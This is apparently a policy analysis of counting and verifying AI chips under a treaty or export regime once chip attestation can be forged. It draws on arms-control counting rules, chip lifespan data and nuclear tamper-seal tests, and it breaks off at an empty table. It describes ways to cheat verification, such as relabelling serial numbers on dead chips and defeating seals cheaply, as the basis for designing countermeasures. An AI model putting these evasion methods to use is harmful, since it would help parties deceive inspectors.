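The 2010 New START Treaty counted the warheads each missile actually carried. Each side declared its loads, and the other could send inspectors up to 18 times a year to check a sample.

Bombers remained an exception. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on them day to day, so counting real loads would have given zero. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the agreed figure of one warhead per bomber as a balance between that practice and the bombers' ability to load weapons stored nearby. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) calculated that this rule would leave about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted, given the forces of the time. *An Independent Assessment of New START*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the rule left no real limit on strategic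 warheads, since a party could add bomber weapons without changing its count.

The rule for missiles encouraged both sides to take warheads off them, because each warhead removed now lowered the count. The United States planned to meet its limit mainly this way and to store many of the warheads. Pifer estimated that it could put enough back within months to deploy perhaps more than 3,000. The negotiators limited this risk by capping launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in use. The US Air Force also planned to convert some bombers to carry only conventional weapons, which would remove them from the count.

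Counting the warheads actually loaded depends on access. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine later prevented their return, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). The United States and Russia then each had to rely largely on their own intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials concluded Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024.

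New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not formally answered Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, and that Russia then said it would observe them for as long as the United States did. In November 2026, President Trump was still seeking a replacement treaty that would include China, but China resisted joining.

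While attestation works, a chip authority can count chips one by one, as inspectors counted weapons under New START. Once attestation can be forged, and if inspectors can visit only some sites, the authority has to use a method closer to that of SALT II, which counted launchers by type and visible features. This count will be less accurate, but it won't depend on the chips' signatures.

### Three ways to count the unverified tier

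The authority's register would list the type and last known holder of each legacy chip in the unverified tier. To add up chips of different speeds, the authority needs a common unit, here the chip-equivalent, which is the performance of one reference chip. The authority could measure performance using total processing performance (TPP), which is already in the US export rules. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

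**Full performance.** Each legacy chip counts at the maximum rating for its type until its holder proves that it has left service. The authority knows how many chips the manufacturer made and who last held them, and it assumes that they all still work at full speed. This follows the rule that SALT II and START I applied to missiles.

The rating should depend on what the hardware can do rather than on any firmware speed limit, which the authority could no longer confirm remotely. START I's 40% rule is a good precedent because it set a minimum warhead count from the missile's physical capacity. An authority could similarly examine a few chips of each type and set a minimum rating from their processing units and memory.

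**A discount** counts each legacy chip at a fraction of its rating. The parties should say which of two reasons they are using. The first is that some old chips have failed, so the full number is too high, and evidence about failure rates can settle the size of the discount. The second is that old chips matter less, as the United States considered bombers less dangerous than missiles, and the size of that discount is a political choice.

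**Declared site capacity.** The authority counts each site as holding as many chips as its power supply and cooling could support, even if some racks are empty. START I treated empty launchers the same way. The count relies on the building and its electrical equipment, which the authority can see. Estimating how much computing a site is actually doing is a separate and harder problem for facility-level monitoring.

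Suppose a treaty caps each party at 200,000 chip-equivalents. One party joins with 100,000 legacy chips rated 1.0 and 60,000 verifiable chips rated 2.0, so its verifiable chips count as 120,000 chip-equivalents. For the site rule, assume that its legacy chips are in separate halls with 168 megawatts of capacity. Each legacy chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the halls have enough power for 120,000 of them.

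| Rule for legacy chips | Legacy chips count as | Party's total | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full performance | 100,000 | 220,000 | 20,000 over |
| 50% discount | 50,000 | 170,000 | 30,000 under |
| 50% discount on the first 40,000 chips only | 80,000 | 200,000 | At the cap |
| Declared site capacity | 120,000 | 240,000 | 40,000 over |

The party has the same chips in every row. It complies if each legacy chip counts as 0.8 or less, because 100,000 × 0.8 + 120,000 = 200,000, which is the limit. In negotiations, a party with many old chips would therefore push for a discount of at least 20%, and a rival with few would resist it. The third row copies START I's rule for bombers, which limited how many could receive the discount.

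### What each rule rewards

Full counting gives a party over the cap a strong reason to scrap legacy chips. In the example, it could comply by retiring 20,000 legacy chips or 10,000 verifiable ones, and would probably choose the legacy chips. Once it is at the cap, retiring two more legacy chips makes room for one new chip that matches their combined performance and usually uses less electricity. The rule therefore speeds up the move to chips that can prove their identity.

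It also penalizes honest holders. Suppose 10,000 of the party's legacy chips failed years ago and its staff threw them away without keeping evidence. Those chips would still count against the party's limit and take up room for 5,000 new ones. If a less honest party hid 10,000 chips before the authority compiled its register, none of them would count. The United States faced a similar problem under START I, which kept counting warheads it had already removed from its missiles. The remedy is a reliable way to prove that a chip has left service.

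Full counting also makes it less useful for a party to secretly pass legacy chips to an ally. The ally gains computing, but the chips still use up room under the supplier's own cap because the supplier cannot prove that it retired them.

A discount has nearly the opposite effects. At 50%, a party that retired a legacy chip would lose 1.0 chip-equivalent of real performance and free only 0.5 under the cap, enough for a quarter of a new chip, so it would keep the old chip for as long as it ran. It would also have 30,000 chip-equivalents of unused room. If it bought 15,000 more verifiable chips, its real computing would reach 250,000 chip-equivalents, a quarter above the cap, with every declaration accurate. If the rules let it buy second-hand legacy chips instead, it could add 60,000 and reach 280,000.

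The discount would also reward a party for losing its proofs. Before the cut-off, a legacy chip that passes attestation counts as 1.0. If it counts as 0.5 the day after, the party in the example gains 50,000 chip-equivalents without moving any chips. It would then have a reason to press for an early cut-off and no reason to let inspectors confirm that its old chips are present, since an inspected chip would presumably count in full again. A party might even claim that newer chips were legacy ones. To prevent this, membership in the tier should be based on the register, and a chip should not qualify merely because it stops responding to attestation requests.

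Counting by site capacity encourages owners to close half-empty halls and discourages them from building ahead of need. But it misses undeclared sites, and a hall can hold better chips than its owner declared. If the party secretly refilled its 168 megawatts with chips rated 2.0 that need 2.1 kilowatts each, the hall would hold 80,000 chips, or 160,000 chip-equivalents, while the count stayed at 120,000. The authority would have to rate each site by the most efficient chip its owner could plausibly install, unless inspectors checked the chip types.

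START I counted a new silo once its builders had poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began if that came earlier. A treaty on chips could similarly count a new hall from the day it is connected to a large power supply, before anyone can install chips in it.

### Combining the rules

The best basis is to count every chip at full performance, because a chip then counts the same before and after the cut-off, and nobody gains from the loss of proof. On its own, though, this rule gives holders little reason to admit inspectors, since inspected and uninspected chips both count as 1.0.

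The authority can use site capacity to give parties a reason to cooperate. If a party lists its legacy chips by site and lets inspectors check a sample, the authority would count the chips on the list toward the party's total. If a party refuses, the authority would count the full capacity of its sites or the number of chips on the register, whichever is higher. In the example, cooperating would lower the party's total from 240,000 to 220,000.

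The party would still be 20,000 over the cap. Negotiators could grant it an openly stated allowance of 20,000 that shrinks by 5,000 a year and ends after four years. START I phased in its cuts in a similar way, with lower ceilings after three, five and seven years. An allowance has the same immediate effect as a 20% discount, but everyone can see how much extra computing it permits and when it ends. A discount grows with the number of old chips a party holds, and its sponsors can later describe it as a technical adjustment.

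A permanent reduction in how much a chip counts should require a physical change to the chip. For missiles other than the Minuteman III, START I let a party count up to two fewer warheads per missile without replacing the platform that held them, but a larger cut meant destroying the platform and fitting a new one. The treaty also required parties to keep land-based missiles of the same type at separate bases if their warhead counts differed. An owner who wanted legacy chips to count for less could, for example, remove the connections that let them work together on large training runs. Inspectors would need to confirm that nobody could easily restore the connections, and the owner would have to house the altered chips apart from the others. Nobody has tested how much such a change would reduce a chip's usefulness, so any lower rating would need experiments first.

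The cap should cover chips in warehouses as well as those in use, for the same reason that New START limited launchers not in use. A party with 50,000 uncounted chips in storage could install them quickly if the agreement collapsed.

### The export version

An export authority can give each buyer, or each country, a quota of chip-equivalents without having to cap a rival's whole stock. Chips whose location is unknown would count against the quota, so a buyer that loses track of its chips could import fewer new ones.

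On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released controls on data centres abroad that rent computing to companies based in China and other restricted countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total across linked sites. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, at some 16,000 TPP each. The threshold concerns the computing that customers use, not missing chips, but it shows that regulators can already add up different chips by performance.

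The rule also presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026). The rule can apply to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs new authorisation if it starts using installed chips to serve restricted companies. A rule on missing chips would take the same approach and count a holder's inability to account for them against the holder.

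Suppose a cloud company has a quota of 10,000 chip-equivalents and has imported 8,000 legacy chips rated 1.0 each. Auditors find 6,500 of them. The company wants to replace its whole fleet and proves that it has retired the 6,500. The 1,500 missing chips still count against its quota, leaving room for 4,250 new chips rated 2.0 each instead of 5,000, a reduction of half a new chip for each missing one.

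That may be too small a penalty. A company that sold the missing chips to a forbidden buyer has already been paid for them, and it might willingly give up 750 future purchases. If each missing chip counted three times, the company could import only 2,750 new chips. A multiple makes more sense here than under a treaty cap, because the rule is meant to deter diversion as well as measure computing. The multiple should fall to one when the company can show that it lost the chips to theft or fire.

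The authority must also decide when a chip counts as "unknown". At the cut-off, every legacy chip would become unknown unless something other than its own replies counted as proof of location. A reasonable rule would treat a chip as located if an audit, an inspector or an intact seal had confirmed its location within the past 12 months. The authority would have to offer enough audits for honest companies to meet that test.

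Many front companies used for smuggling never plan to buy again, so a buyer's quota does not deter them. The authority could charge the chips to the ultimate parent company, the level at which links to restricted countries are assessed under the November rule. If the parent is also a shell, the remaining option is a country quota. This gives the country's government a reason to police its resellers, since every diverted chip reduces what its other companies can import, but it also penalizes those companies for someone else's smuggling.

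A country quota would need a new legal basis because the November rule rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers. The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. The department said it might impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which is the kind of record a country would need to dispute its count. The Commerce Department could begin with individual companies in those five countries, where it already has to approve most shipments, and move to country totals only if missing chips keep leading to companies that no longer exist.

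## How fast old chips leave service

If most legacy chips wore out within a few years, an authority could put up with a rough count until they were gone. But a chip can disappear from its owner's accounts, or from its owner's building, and still work. Four kinds of exit are easy to confuse:

- failure, when a chip breaks beyond repair;
- accounting depreciation, when the owner has written the chip's value down to nothing;
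- economic obsolescence, when running the chip costs more than its computing is worth;
- resale, when the chip goes to another owner.

Chips leave service only when they fail or become obsolete, and a chip that is obsolete for one owner may still be worth running for another.

### Failures

The most commonly quoted failure rate is 9% a year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which Shilov described for the technology site Tom's Hardware in 2024. Faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, there would be about 1,490 interruptions a year, equal to 9% of the number of chips.

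However, engineers can often restart a faulty GPU, or repair it and put it back, so an interruption does not always mean that a chip has left service. An AFP report that SpaceDaily carried in December 2025 gave the 9% as an annual failure rate, without making this distinction.

Later studies also measure errors rather than permanent losses. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. A small control processor on the GPU failed most often, and memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the hardware. The study estimates that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity for failures, but that figure includes cover for GPUs that are only temporarily down.

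*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites research on a 3,000-GPU cluster where the average time between failures was at most 56.6 hours. That is at least 155 failures a year, or about 5 per 100 GPUs, though some of those GPUs would have recovered. It also cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, so the good record of older chips may not carry over to newer ones.

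Goedecke, a software engineer who reviewed the evidence on his blog, says hard data is scarce because modern AI data centres are so new. He found an anonymous comment about a university cluster that had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which is under 4% a year. He also reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which NVIDIA began selling in 2020. Amazon may have replaced GPUs inside those servers, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years, which Shilov attributed to an unnamed Google architect.

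A loss of 5–9% of chips a year is a reasonable working range, though the upper end is probably too high for permanent losses.

### Depreciation schedules

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* puts the usual period for AI chips at five or six years. An authority that treated the end of that period as the retirement date would expect the H100s sold in 2023 to be out of service by 2029.

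Companies change their depreciation schedules for reasons that have little to do with wear. Amazon lengthened its period for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that Amazon later moved to six years, then cut the period for some AI hardware back to five in 2025 because the technology was advancing faster. Meta extended the period for most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which reduced its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion. A 2025 comparison by theCUBE Research found that six years was the most common period, with shorter periods at two smaller cloud companies, Nebius and Lambda.

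In October 2026, Microsoft extended the expected life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. The change covers the buildings but not the chips inside, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*.

Companies also keep using chips that are fully depreciated. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying in October that Meta would probably go on using its GPUs "for a while" after writing them off.

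### When an old chip stops paying

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating the useful lives of their chips (Fortune, 2025). He estimated that this would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains how a working chip could become worthless. Each new generation does more computing per watt, so an owner short of electricity can earn several times as much by using the same power for new chips. At some point the old chips no longer earn enough to cover the cost of running them.

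The evidence from 2026 favours longer service lives. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* quotes its chief executive saying in August that prices for older chips are "at or above where it was years ago". Zuckerberg said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Both men have an interest in such claims because their companies own many old GPUs. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, whose interest is even clearer, said in October 2026 that the company's GPUs last eight years or more, according to iXBT's *Nvidia* (2026). Less than a year before, NVIDIA had been defending an estimate of four to six years. A signed contract is better evidence than a forecast, and MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about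 big tech's depreciation schedule* finds that Microsoft's cloud business did not retire three earlier NVIDIA models until seven to nine years after their launch.

Old chips stay in use because computing is scarce and because old data halls often can't take new equipment. In August, CoreWeave's customers had contracted for 4.2 gigawatts of capacity, but it had only 1.5 gigawatts running. A hall built for about 20 kilowatts per rack can cool several A100 servers in each rack, at 6.5 kilowatts per server. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Until the hall is rebuilt, its operator can either keep using old chips or leave the racks empty.

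Owners will rarely retire an H100 because of its electricity cost alone. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one all year costs about $1,230, or 14 cents an hour. Its owner would have reason to switch it off only if an hour of its computing sold for less than the cost of electricity, staff and space, or if better hardware could use the same power. Rents could fall that far if the shortage ended, and many old chips might then leave service within a year or two, but an authority can't predict or control when that would happen.

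### Resale

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. While they hold their chips, an authority can reach most of the stock by dealing with five companies. If one of them sells 10,000 legacy chips to fifty buyers who take 200 each, the authority has fifty sites to check instead of one, and the new owners may have no compliance staff.

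Secondhand sales also cross borders. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous guide, reminds data-centre operators that export controls still apply when they resell a GPU overseas. It also tells them to follow NIST's guidelines on wiping data from retired equipment, and cites the $155 million in fines and settlements that the bank Morgan Stanley paid over a badly managed disposal. Wiping protects the previous owner's data but does not affect the device key, and the chip can be reused immediately.

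### The count falls slowly, the share quickly

If a fraction *r* of the remaining chips leaves service each year, the number left after *t* years is *N* = *N*₀ × (1 − *r*)^*t*, where *N*₀ is the number at the start. Of 100,000 chips, about 77,000 remain after five years at a 5% annual loss and 62,000 at 9%. Reaching 10,000 would take about 45 years at 5% and 24 years at 9%. An authority that wanted to reach 10,000 in five years would need 37% of the remaining chips to leave service each year.

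The formula can include retirement as a second factor. If 5% of chips fail each year and owners scrap 10% of the rest, about 46,000 of an original 100,000 are left after five years. This assumes a steady rate, but owners tend to retire whole halls at once.

Legacy chips' share of the world's computing falls much faster than the chips leave service, because new chips keep arriving and each generation is more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, provided 87% of the computing on NVIDIA chips at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later, although the amount of Ampere computing in use grew by about a tenth.

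The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to the latest estimate, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates to 29 October 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive. The estimate covers new sales, not the total computing power in use, but if sales keep growing at that pace, the total will eventually grow at the same pace.

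If every chip sold after some date has a post-quantum device key, total computing grows by a factor *g* each year, and a fraction *r* of legacy computing is lost each year, the legacy share after *t* years is ((1 − *r*) / *g*)^*t*. The shares in the table assume a 5% annual loss, and the table includes a slower growth rate for comparison.

| Years after the last legacy sale | Left of 100,000 chips at 5% loss | Left of 100,000 chips at 9% loss | Legacy share if computing grows 2.5× a year | Legacy share if computing grows 1.5× a year |
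|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 91,000 | 38% | 63% |
| 2 | 90,000 | 83,000 | 14% | 40% |
| 3 | 86,000 | 75,000 | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 77,000 | 62,000 | 0.8% | 10% |

Raising the loss rate from 5% to 9% would only cut the five-year share from 0.8% to 0.6%. The share falls almost entirely because total computing grows, and five years of growth at 2.5× a year would leave the world with almost 100 times as much computing as at the start. Electricity shortages could prevent that, so the slower-growth column is worth planning for.

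The stock of legacy chips keeps growing with the rest of computing until manufacturers stop selling them. If computing grows 2.5× a year, about 60% of what is in use at any time is less than a year old. If manufacturers sold their last legacy chips at the end of 2029, most legacy computing would therefore be nearly new, with years of use left. The specimen clause bars new exports of legacy chips from 2030 and stops accepting their attestations at the end of 2031. At the faster growth rate, the legacy share would be 14% by then, assuming manufacturers also switched the chips they sell at home on the day the export bar took effect.

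### Who keeps them longest

A falling share matters most to a treaty body that wants to know whether a party could train a frontier model. Epoch AI measured how long five AI chip designs, starting with NVIDIA's V100 from 2017, went from release to their last known use in training one of the ten largest models at the time. The median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. A stock of chips older than that is unlikely to produce a leading model.

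The surviving chips can still do a lot. According to theCUBE Research, a GPU spends its first two years on training and the next four on progressively less demanding inference, which means running finished models for users. Inference can often run on a single server of eight GPUs, so the old chips need not stay together in a large, visible site. And 62,000 surviving H100s would be almost four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. For an export authority trying to keep a particular capability from a particular buyer, the number of surviving chips matters more than the share that survives.

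The chips that last longest may also be the hardest to verify. Buyers in countries under export controls can't replace their H100s when better chips come out, as a large cloud company can, so they will repair old chips and run them for as long as possible. Epoch AI's analysis of trade data, published in September 2026, found a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, and the owners of smuggled chips have no legal way to trade them in. Forgery gives owners another reason to keep legacy chips, because they can use a server to fake the attestation of a legacy chip that has been moved elsewhere, but not that of a chip with a post-quantum key.

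So the share of chips with wrong reported locations rises as the pool shrinks. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 legacy chips are not where their owners say they are. If half of the other 98,000 leave service and all 2,000 stay, that share rises from 2% to almost 4%.

### Paying owners to give them up

An authority could retire chips sooner by buying and destroying them. It would have to pay owners as much as they would get by keeping or selling the chips. Epoch AI calculates an average new price of $25,000 for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, based on Huang's statement that the company had sold 4 million for $100 billion. Blockworks reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value, so a buy-back today would cost almost $20,000 per chip, or almost $2 billion for 100,000 chips. The AFP report of December 2025 included a warning that chips lose 85–90% of their value in three to four years. After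 that loss, 100,000 chips would cost between $250 million and $375 million.

Prices will probably be nearer the lower figure by the early 2030s, but an authority that needs the chips out of service sooner has to pay the market rate. Even then, $2 billion would pay for more than 80 years of the replacement checks estimated earlier at $2 million a month. Buying selectively makes more sense. The 71% of computing that five companies own is the easiest part to inspect, so the money should go to small owners at scattered sites. Buying 5,000 of their chips at $20,000 each would cost $100 million.

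A trade-in shifts some of the cost to the manufacturer, which takes back a legacy chip and gives a discount on one with a post-quantum key. The manufacturer gains a sale, and an authority could add an incentive by licensing new chips more readily to owners who hand in old ones. But the owners with the strongest reason to keep old chips are those whose data halls can't cool new racks, so a trade-in scheme would need to offer them an air-cooled replacement.

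Neither scheme reaches a smuggler who doesn't want to explain where the chips came from. The authority could offer to buy chips without asking about their origin, at a price somewhat below the market's so that nobody smuggles chips to sell to the scheme. It would lose evidence for prosecutions, and anyone with a use for the computing would still outbid it.

### Proof of destruction

Under the counting rules in the previous section, a retired chip makes room for a new one, so owners have a reason to falsely report chips as destroyed. The most damaging fraud is to put the serial number of a working chip on a dead one and have the dead one shredded. The register then shows the working chip as destroyed, so nobody looks for it.

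A witnessed procedure could prevent this in four steps:

1. An official takes custody of the chip and plugs it into the authority's own server, which has no network connection.
2. The server challenges the chip, checks the signed reply against the public key in the register, and has the chip run a demanding task.
3. Officials shred the package that holds the processor and its memory. Cutting the circuit board is not enough, because a workshop could move the package to another board.
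4. The authority marks that public key as destroyed in the register, adds the date and the witnesses' names, and signs the entry with a post-quantum key.

A signature is still useful in step 2 after the keys become breakable, because the official has the chip on the bench and a genuine GPU can sign only with the key in its own fuses. To cheat, the owner would have to hide a second processor on the board, loaded with another chip's computed key. Officials could open or X-ray a sample of boards to look for hidden processors.

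The labor for witnessed destruction is cheap compared with the chips. If two witnesses spend five minutes on each chip, 10,000 chips take about 1,700 hours of labor, roughly one person's working year. At $150,000 for that year, the labor costs $15 a chip, not counting the shredder and transport.

Dead chips are harder to verify because they cannot sign anything. The authority would have to match markings on the package to the manufacturer's shipping records and check any tag that inspectors attached while the chip still worked. It could also compare the number of chips reported dead with expected failure rates. An owner of 10,000 chips can expect to lose about 500 to 900 in a year. If the owner reports 2,000 dead, the authority should examine them before taking any off the register. An owner who has already thrown them away should have to show repair records or warranty claims from the time.

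## Tags and seals: the record from nuclear safeguards

Once device keys are forgeable, officials will have to identify working chips much as they identify dead ones, by physical marks. A tag lets an inspector standing at a server recognise a chip that the authority has registered. It cannot answer a challenge sent from another country, so it shows where a chip is only on the day of a visit. The authority therefore also needs a seal on the server, which shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit.

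### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors put seals on containers, hatches and casks, and on the monitoring equipment they leave behind. Anyone can break a seal, but it is supposed to be hard to repair or replace one without leaving a trace. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, roughly 100 for each of the 275 or so inspectors it regularly sends into the field. According to the IAEA, more than 17,000 of them were passive seals, which need no power.

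The traditional passive seal is a copper and brass cup the size of a coin. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the inspector passes a wire through the closure and snaps a cap over the point where the wire's ends meet. To check the seal, the inspector removes it and sends it to headquarters. Staff there examine the random scratches inside that identify it, and the result arrives after the inspector has left the site.

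Inspectors can check a COBRA seal on the spot. Its cable contains many optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. A camera records the pattern of light that comes through, and the inspector later compares a new image with the first. The IAEA uses about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually together with a metal seal.

Electronic seals send pulses of light around a fibre loop and record a break if a pulse fails to return. Inspectors can read some of these seals remotely and compare the record with video from the site.

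In each case the inspector checks that the seal is the one fitted last time and that nobody has opened it. Neither check identifies what is inside. A seal on a server would be evidence about eight particular chips only if an inspector had identified those chips before sealing the server.

### The tests at Los Alamos and Argonne

In 1992, Roger Johnston took charge of the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The team tried to defeat seals as a cheat would. Defeating a seal means getting past it and leaving it, or a substitute, in a state that passes inspection.

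The team defeated every seal it studied in detail. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs. The total had reached 94 when Johnston and Garcia published *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* in 1996, and 244 when Johnston published *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* in 2006. Of the 244 designs, 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world.

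| | 94 designs (1996) | 244 designs (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Share defeated | 100% | 100% |
| What the averages cover | All 132 attacks | The fastest attack on each design |
| Average time per seal | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes (median 43 seconds) |
| Average cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $78 (median $5) |
| Extra time gained per extra dollar of seal price | Less than 1 second | 0.3 seconds |

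The times are for one well-practised person with ordinary tools. They exclude learning the attack, which often took much longer than the 2.3 hours the team needed on average to devise it. Attacking a second seal of the same design cost 62 cents on average.

At these averages, an owner who wanted to remove 1,000 chips from 125 sealed servers would need one person working about three hours, and about $155, to defeat the seals. A single Hopper chip sells for around $25,000.

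The 100% figure is less certain than it looks. The team developed 393 attacks on the 244 designs and proved only 7% of them, about 28, in rigorous blind tests on the people who used or inspected the seals. Informal tests supported another 7%. For 52%, seal users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The team judged the remaining 34% successful from its own experience, because it had no user to test them on. But a state would have far more people and money than one tester with ordinary tools, so the results may still overstate the seals' security.

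Johnston and Warner reported in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, written at Argonne around 2010, that the people who fit and inspect seals "almost always lack" the specific training and practice they need. Johnston had also reported in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) that most inspectors had no genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking, and that few users would pay for better training, even in high-security work.

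General expertise did not make up for this. At a conference on seals, the team asked 72 tamper-detection specialists to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had tampered with. They did no better than chance.

### How officials responded

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced some of the results in a press release, which included the researchers' view that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed. The IAEA and the US Departments of Defense and Energy asked the team for advice. According to its own page, the Vulnerability Assessment Team also wrote a training course on seals for the Defense Department.

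The IAEA has kept using seals, and an October 2022 article in its magazine described them as "a simple and effective means to meet an important verification need". Johnston's view hardened, and he wrote in a 2014 letter to Physics Today, *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific, viable solutions*, that he had seen no evidence that current tags and seals were useful beyond "security theater", and that they could not withstand resourceful hobbyists, let alone a nuclear state.

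The two sides differ partly because Johnston's team tested seals on their own, while the IAEA combines them with cameras and nuclear material accounting. A state that defeats a seal may therefore still be caught. A chip regime would have the same defence only if it also used cameras and kept count of the chips.

The IAEA has since developed a passive seal that inspectors can check on site. Software compares the seal with reference photographs and records who fitted and checked it, where and when, details that inspectors used to write down by hand. The IAEA planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and eventually to replace all the copper and brass seals. The new seal removes the slow trip to headquarters and some of the clerical errors. These changes do not by themselves make a seal harder to defeat, and an authority that wanted to copy the design should first ask for the results of tests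 in which people tried to defeat it.

The IAEA is concerned that someone could bypass and repair its devices or counterfeit them, according to DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have built a prototype container that addresses this with a material that "bruises". *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes beads that turn brown when someone tries to tamper with the contents.

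### What a chip regime should copy, and what it should avoid

About 60% of the attacks in the 2006 study had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes to how people fitted and inspected the seal. Johnston concluded that a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. An authority should therefore give each inspector a genuine seal for comparison, examples of tampered ones and regular practice. It could also slip altered seals into routine inspections and record how many the inspectors find.

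An inspector who spots only one in ten altered seals would almost certainly find at least one among 125 altered seals if the checks were independent. They probably aren't, because a tampering method that fools an inspector once is likely to fool the same inspector again. Sending a second inspector with different training would help more than having the first one check more seals.

The authority should also keep a numbered stock of seals, issue them only to named inspectors and collect every used one, because Johnston found that many companies disposed of used seals carelessly.

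Spending more on each seal would do little, as the table shows, and the electronic seals tested were not substantially better. Johnston observed that inspectors with an electronic reader often accept its reading despite obvious physical damage to the seal. If an electronic seal reports remotely by signing with an RSA or elliptic-curve key, the machine that forges a chip's attestation can also forge the seal's report. The same applies to cameras, even though the IAEA protects the cryptographic secrets in its newer ones with active tamper detection. An authority should buy only seals and cameras that use post-quantum signatures or a secret shared with the authority alone.

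Sealing is harder in nuclear safeguards than in ordinary security because the suspect owns what is being sealed. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, pointed out that a state under inspection owns both the building and the items inside it, and can use national resources to cheat. They found that the IAEA had nevertheless adopted seals designed for American domestic use with only minor changes. A data-centre company that bought ordinary cargo seals for its servers would make the same mistake.

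The owner may also insist on handling the equipment. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, noted that treaty inspectors are sometimes allowed only to watch while the facility's staff fit or remove a seal, and that few if any seals are designed for an installer who might cheat. Their proposed solution is an "anti-evidence" seal:

1. When the inspector fits it, the seal stores a secret that only the inspectorate knows.
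2. If the seal detects an opening, it erases the secret at once.
3. At the next visit, the inspector asks for a code that depends on the secret. A missing or wrong code means that someone has opened the seal.

A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until the inspector returns, which gives a cheat time to hide it. With this kind of seal, the cheat would have to restore information that no longer exists. A guess at a four-byte secret would have a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding. The code also shows that the inspector checked the seal, since nobody can report the code without reading it there. One prototype used less than $8 of parts and computed its codes with a hash function, so Shor's algorithm would not break it.

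The team that proposed these seals also built them, so other people should test them. Johnston and Warner made the same point about security products in general. They listed 25 warning signs of security that only looks effective, including urgency, pride in a favourite technology and hostile testing that starts too late to change the design. By their count, 16 of the signs often apply to nuclear seal programmes, while six often apply to the rule that two people must be present for sensitive work. They acknowledge that the scoring is a matter of judgement, but the sign about late testing is easy to act on. If seals have to be on servers by the end of 2029, testers should have the candidate designs in 2027.

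Johnston and Warner recognised that even a weak seal programme helps by giving inspectors a reason to enter the site, where they can look around and talk to staff.

### Candidates for AI chips

No one appears to have published a hostile test of any of these methods on AI chips, so the ratings below are inferred from the nuclear record and from how servers are built.

| Candidate | Can it still be added to chips in service? | What a maintenance visit does to it |
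|---|---|---|
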